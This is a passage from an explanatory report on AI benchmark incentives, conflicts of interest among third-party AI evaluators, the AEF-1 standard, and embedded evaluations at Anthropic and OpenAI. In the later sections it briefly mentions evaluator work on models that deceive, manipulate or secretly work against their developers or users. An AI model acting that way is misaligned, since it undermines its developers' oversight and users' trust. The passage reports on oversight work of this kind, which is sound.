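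The lab wants a high and predictable published score at a low cost. It chooses its effort a to make this as large as possible:

v′Aa − ½a′Ca − (r/2)v′Σv

The first term is the expected score, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is a penalty for risk, which does not depend on effort. The lab adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens when Ca = A′v. Its effort is then a = C⁻¹A′v, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C and plays the part of division. Average performance is Aa, so it equals AC⁻¹A′v. Haupt and colleagues write M for AC⁻¹A′, which gives a short result:

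performance = Mv

Each entry in M is how much performance on one item rises when the designer puts more weight on that item or another. The entry for two different items is large if the same training improves both. The cost of the lab's effort is ½v′Mv.

The designer, who is assumed to act for society, counts the value of the improved performance and subtracts the lab's costs and risk:

W(v) = w′Mv − ½v′Mv − (r/2)v′Σv

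At the best weights, a small change in v makes no difference to W. This requires Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, and solving for v gives

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With a single item, M and Σ become ordinary numbers, x and s, and the formula becomes v* = xw / (x + rs). The best weight, v*, equals the item's value to society, w, when there is no noise. Noise lowers the best weight because a risk-averse lab needs more reward before it will invest in a score that depends partly on luck.

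This gives even an impartial designer a reason to favour coding. Suppose coding and management are equally valuable, with w = 0.5 for each, and equally easy to improve, with x = 2. Unit tests grade coding precisely, so rs is 0, but human judges of management work disagree so much that rs is 2. The best weights are 0.5 for coding and 0.25 for management. A benchmark's tilt towards easily graded work therefore doesn't prove that a sponsor influenced it, although paying for more careful grading would reduce the tilt.

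### Adding a sponsor

Haupt and colleagues do not include a sponsor, but their model can show what one might cost. Suppose a company that sells coding tools pays for a benchmark of office work and chooses its weights. Society values coding and clerical skill equally, so w = (0.5, 0.5). The company counts only coding, so v = (1, 0). If there is no noise, the best choice is v = w, and subtracting W(v) from W(w) gives the loss from any other weights:

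loss = ½(w − v)′M(w − v)

The size of this effect depends on whether coding skill carries over to clerical work. To illustrate, two invented versions of the matrix M both have 2 on the diagonal, so putting weight on a skill improves that skill by the same amount in each. The off-diagonal entries are 0 in the first version, where the skills are unrelated, and 1 in the second, where training for one skill also helps the other.

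| | Unrelated skills | Skills that spill over |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Coding and clerical performance with coding weights | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Net benefit with coding weights | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of the benefit lost | All | One third |

If the two skills are unrelated, the sponsor's choice eliminates the entire benefit. Half of the loss comes from the clerical skill, which nobody develops. The other half comes from coding, because the lab keeps spending on it after further improvement is worth less to society than it costs. If gains in coding also improve clerical performance, only a third of the benefit is lost, even though the benchmark has no clerical tasks.

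The usual defence of coding benchmarks is that programming develops general abilities, such as planning and careful reasoning, that help with other work. In this example, the strength of that defence depends on the size of the spillover entry, k. The share lost is (2 − k) / (2 + k), which is 60 per cent when k is 0.5. It reaches zero only when k is 2, where training for coding helps clerical work as much as it helps coding.

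Nobody has measured k for leading models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' scores, which suggests large spillovers, although that factor partly reflects the models' size. But METR found that models had far shorter time horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for coding, and this gap should have been much smaller if coding skill transferred fully.

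The example contains no outcome bias because it has only one lab, so there is no competitor for the benchmark to disadvantage. It probably overstates the loss, because the lab cares only about its score. In practice, an AI company can also earn money from customers who want clerical work done, so it has a reason to develop that skill even if no benchmark rewards it. The danger is greatest for skills that lack both a benchmark and paying customers.

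### Applying the model to existing tests

Haupt and colleagues also estimated the three main quantities (value, ease of improvement and noise) for questions in OLMES, a standard collection that includes MMLU and other multiple-choice tests. They estimated value using Workbank, the survey of workers' wishes behind JobBench, and used a language model to match the questions to O*NET work activities.

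Few of the questions reflected what workers wanted. Only 6 per cent of the links between questions and activities were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. In a comparison of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions ranked below at least one general-knowledge question on both measures of what workers wanted. The comparison covers only usefulness to workers, not other reasons to test mathematics, such as progress in science.

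Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and more pretraining on 14 per cent. The questions where pretraining was cheapest cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those where fine-tuning was. A benchmark that weights all questions equally would therefore encourage labs to work on what fine-tuning can fix.

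Haupt and colleagues warn that they used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and that workers' wishes don't account for the interests of customers and students or for public safety. They estimated each quantity separately and have not calculated a full set of best weights for any real benchmark. Most of the information a designer would need to use the formula is still unknown.

### A simulated market for evaluation

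The formula also leaves out competitors, customers and the press. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market that includes all three. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford is a senior author of both this paper and the one by Haupt and colleagues, so the two papers share some of their outlook.

The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each AI model has a skill level in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark and each customer group weights those skills differently. Over 40 rounds, the companies invest, the evaluator publishes scores, and the customers choose. In some runs, language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the strategic decisions for the companies, regulator and funders. In others, fixed rules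 determined those decisions.

Dave and colleagues used this to study holdout sets. They measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark tests. When they replaced public benchmarks with private holdouts, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. On each of these three, the gap widened in all ten runs in which language models made the decisions.

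This happens because the simulated holdouts weight the skills somewhat differently from the public versions. The public clinical reasoning test depends mostly on knowledge, but its holdout gives more credit for reasoning, which the companies had developed further because other benchmarks rewarded it. A hypothetical model that scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge would get 60.5 on a public test weighted 65 per cent towards knowledge and 35 per cent towards reasoning. It would get 65 on a holdout that weights the two equally, although neither the model nor customer satisfaction has improved.

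Secrecy alone did not produce this pattern, since no benchmark widened consistently when the private versions kept the public weights. A private test that requires a different mix of skills from the public one can mislead customers even if no developer has seen a question, so anyone building a holdout set should check that the two mixes match.

Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results depend heavily on their choices. They wrote the holdout weights by hand and assigned the customers' needs from indirect evidence. In the runs with fixed rules, adding a test of professional expertise to the opening set stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening, and measuring satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety reversed the result on four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues did not test whether any real holdout shifts its weights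 in this way, so the count of ten against three does not show how often private tests fail in practice.

They also ran a small test of an evaluator that sells services to the companies it ranks. Companies could pay to enter several versions of a model and publish only the best score, and could pay for early information about new benchmarks. The average gap between scores and satisfaction grew slightly in both runs that used language models, as one would expect from Arena's private variants. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose on average in 30 runs with fixed rules, so the test does not show who gains.

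Dave and colleagues outline a further experiment on benchmark sponsorship, prompted by OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, but have not run it. In the simulation, one company would help pay for a benchmark and learn its weights some rounds before its competitors. The experiment would test whether the sponsor mainly gains an advantage or whether competitors can infer the weights from the sponsor's investments.

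## AEF-1: a proposed standard for independent evaluators

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum released *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which gave AI evaluators a rule comparable to medical journals' requirement that authors declare their financial interests. The Forum is a network of twelve organisations that test AI systems or study how others test them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, another member, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It co-developed AEF-1, and METR staff contributed to the standard.

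### What an evaluator has to do

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The critic Joe Bak-Coleman has quoted its clauses on control and staff, and SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the standard. Together they give these main terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Payment | An evaluator may charge the developer for its costs, but the fee can't depend on the results |
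| Control | The developer of the tested system must not control the evaluator through its organisation or its finances |
| Ownership | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it |
| Staff | The evaluator states whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor |
| Access | The evaluator describes which versions of the model it could test, and says so if that was not enough |
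| Methods | The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up |
| Publication | The developer may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of unfavourable results |

SecureBio adds that if an evaluator removes anything, the evaluator says whether the removal affects the conclusions. The clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes require disclosure of staff conflicts of interest, but none requires the person to step aside. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with a tie to a relevant company may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

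AEF-1 is voluntary. The Forum points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which were involved in creating it.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about financial ties. Its conditions are that leading AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. The signatories include the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, who signed in a personal capacity. Artificial Analysis would probably not meet the condition on commercial business, because AI developers are among its customers.

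### The donors behind the evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are much closer to the AI industry than the word "independent" suggests. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity with ties to BP and Shell funded the groups that inspected those companies.

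Bak-Coleman also criticises METR using its own policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR would fail such a test. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally rule out an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

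These connections are real, but neither critic shows that one of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman links to the Cochrane review of drug trials, which measured the effect of a manufacturer paying for a study of its own product. Nobody has measured the effect of a donor who owns shares in an AI company and gives money to a foundation that supports an evaluator. Even the direction of that effect is uncertain, because the shares give the donor a reason to want reassuring results, while many of these foundations fund evaluations because they fear AI and want someone to look for dangers. There is stronger evidence that foundations affect which subjects evaluators cover, since Open Philanthropy published a list of subjects it would not fund.

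The Forum's side has said little in reply. According to Bak-Coleman, people involved in the project got in touch and pointed to AEF-1. METR defends its own funding more generally, saying that money from outside the AI companies has been crucial to choosing its research and keeping it accurate. Somebody has to pay for months of expert work, and the developers, who can most easily afford it, have the most direct interest in the result. Firms that rely on selling tests, such as Arena, also have developers as customers. Foundations are therefore the practical alternative until governments pay for much more. This is a good argument for taking a foundation's money, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator shouldn't publish what it knows about its donors' shares in AI companies.

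### The gaps in the checklist

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviews AEF-1. The clearest gap is that the checklist covers only current jobs. The question is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the company last month or is about to join it can answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

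Both situations have come up. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question on simultaneous employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and its checklist does not mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the question, but AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". Talks about a job clearly fall under it, and Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own list of disclosures. The former OpenAI employee's case shows that a general clause is not enough, because each evaluator decides what is relevant. A one-line question about the past four years and any current talks about a job would fix this.

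Another gap is that the clause on control covers only the developer of the system under test, so Anthropic could control an organisation that evaluates OpenAI without breaching the clause. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is a possible example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the work. The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap by ruling out ownership by any leading AI company, though it doesn't specify how large a stake counts.

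Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in a company to his sister, and says that no question on the checklist would reveal this. No question would reveal donors' stakes in AI companies either. The general clause could cover both, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own.

The hardest problem is that an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Disclosure can't solve this, because every evaluator who depends on a company's permission has the same conflict. Open Philanthropy noted in its call for better evaluations that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but the letter doesn't require a company to let the evaluator return. Gyges makes this objection to METR's work at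 Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has there. A multi-year contract would reduce the pressure, and a legal right of access would remove most of it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Their companies' first agreements test how much protection AEF-1's publication terms give in practice.

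METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

The new terms, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, are better as written. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redaction right covers "any non-public information", which includes most of what an embedded evaluator is there to see. Anthropic removed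 a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

This probably complies with AEF-1. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, said that redactions had affected the evidence for them, and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. But readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, so its independence matters more. The review with the weaker rights was published in full because METR had seen only a written report, but as evaluators get deeper access, more of what they learn will be secret.

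Anthropic also has its own definition of independence, under which an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR receives free computing credits from AI companies, and it is debatable whether these amount to operational dependence. The Forum's letter would require Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic.

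On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Its rules include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". If cool off periods are waiting times between working for an assessor and working for OpenAI, they address job offers, which AEF-1's checklist does not cover.

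According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman had promised "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of that promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

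Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo would not be able to tell whether the models can act against users. AEF-1 would not have stopped OpenAI from doing this, but a rule that evaluators must say when their access was inadequate keeps a company from presenting a restricted test as a clean result.

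### Which earlier problems AEF-1 would have prevented

Many of the disputes over benchmarks began before AEF-1 existed. Judged by the terms above, it would have prevented some of the secrecy but few of the unequal advantages:

| Problem | Effect of AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI released FrontierMath without naming OpenAI as its funder | Prevented, because Epoch would have had to disclose the funding |
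| Contributors did not know who would receive their solutions | Not prevented, because the disclosures are for readers of the results |
| OpenAI had FrontierMath solutions that its competitors could not get | Not prevented |
| Mercor and Scale AI rank companies that buy their data | Disclosed but allowed |
| Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI | Disclosed when Scale tests Meta's competitors; possibly barred when it tests Meta |
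| Developers hid the scores of private variants on Arena | Prevented only if private tests count as evaluations |
| Developers received the public's prompts from Arena | Not prevented |

Scale AI is a stronger example than Goodfire of the gap on competitors. When Scale ranks an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer under test, so the clause on control does not apply to Meta, however large its stake in Scale.

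SecureBio's additions to AEF-1 would have addressed more of the problems in the FrontierMath case than AEF-1 alone. SecureBio keeps holdout sets that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. It doesn't give companies the solutions even to tasks they can see, and it reports only summary scores so that they can't work on individual questions. It also forbids training on any part of its tests, whereas Epoch had only a verbal promise about training. If the Forum adopted SecureBio's extra rules, AEF-1 would cover access advantage as well as conflicts of interest.

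AEF-1 would not have applied to GDPval or SWE-Lancer at all. OpenAI built and ran them itself, and the standard is for third parties.

### Who chooses what to test

AEF-1 gives the evaluator control over methods, so a developer can't pick the individual tasks once an evaluation has begun. This protects against a developer leaving out questions its model fails. The terms that Bak-Coleman and SecureBio describe don't require an evaluator to explain why it tests one capability and not another, or to list what it leaves out, so an evaluator could meet all of them while only ever testing programming.

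Embedded evaluators have even less freedom, because they and the company agree on the scope in advance. In its letter, the Forum asks for access like that of senior employees, but only for the purposes of the evaluation, so a company can grant full access and still limit it to a narrow subject. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' claims about safety. This makes the work precise and the result easy to state, but it also gives the developer a large part in setting the agenda, because evaluators have nothing to test on subjects where the developer makes no claim. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own, used "where appropriate".

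The letter comes closest to addressing coverage when it asks companies to embed several organisations across a range of priority risks, but this covers only risks, not the office, teaching or care work that benchmarks neglect. Which harms to study is also disputed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people".

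### Other remedies

Several proposals would change who pays for evaluations or who chooses what they test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. If six companies paid equal shares of an evaluator's budget, a company that disliked a report could withdraw only a sixth of the funding. This would reduce outcome bias but do much less to fix gaps in coverage. Companies that all sell coding tools have the same reason to pay for coding tests, so a fund run by their own industry body might leave the same gaps.

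The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If this clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, they would no longer need to please a company to get access for their next job. It could also commission tests in neglected fields, but only if its remit extended beyond safety.

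Public bodies are also working out who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American bills, executive actions and industry plans. Legislation could give evaluators a right of access, which a voluntary standard cannot.

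A simpler remedy is to publish with every benchmark a statement of who paid for it, who owns the tasks, and who saw the tasks, solutions and early results. Epoch AI has promised much of this for its own benchmarks, and Bansal and Maini want evaluators to declare their financial ties to developers. AEF-1 could easily require such a statement. With one, readers would have known in November 2024 most of what they learned about FrontierMath in January 2025.

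None of these statements would show what a benchmark leaves out. EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, lists uneven coverage among the problems holding back AI research and policy. A coverage report could state the domain a benchmark is supposed to represent, the share of it that the tasks cover, the weight of each part, the kinds of work its makers excluded, and who made those decisions. OpenAI's GDPval paper contains most of this information, and the makers of a new benchmark would already know most of it.

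Benchmark makers would have to agree on a unit for measuring coverage, or they would choose the most flattering one. A report could give the share of job families and the share of individual duties that the benchmark covers. It should also separate work the makers left out because nobody could grade it from work the sponsor did not want to pay for. Better grading methods would help with the first, but only another source of money would help with the second.
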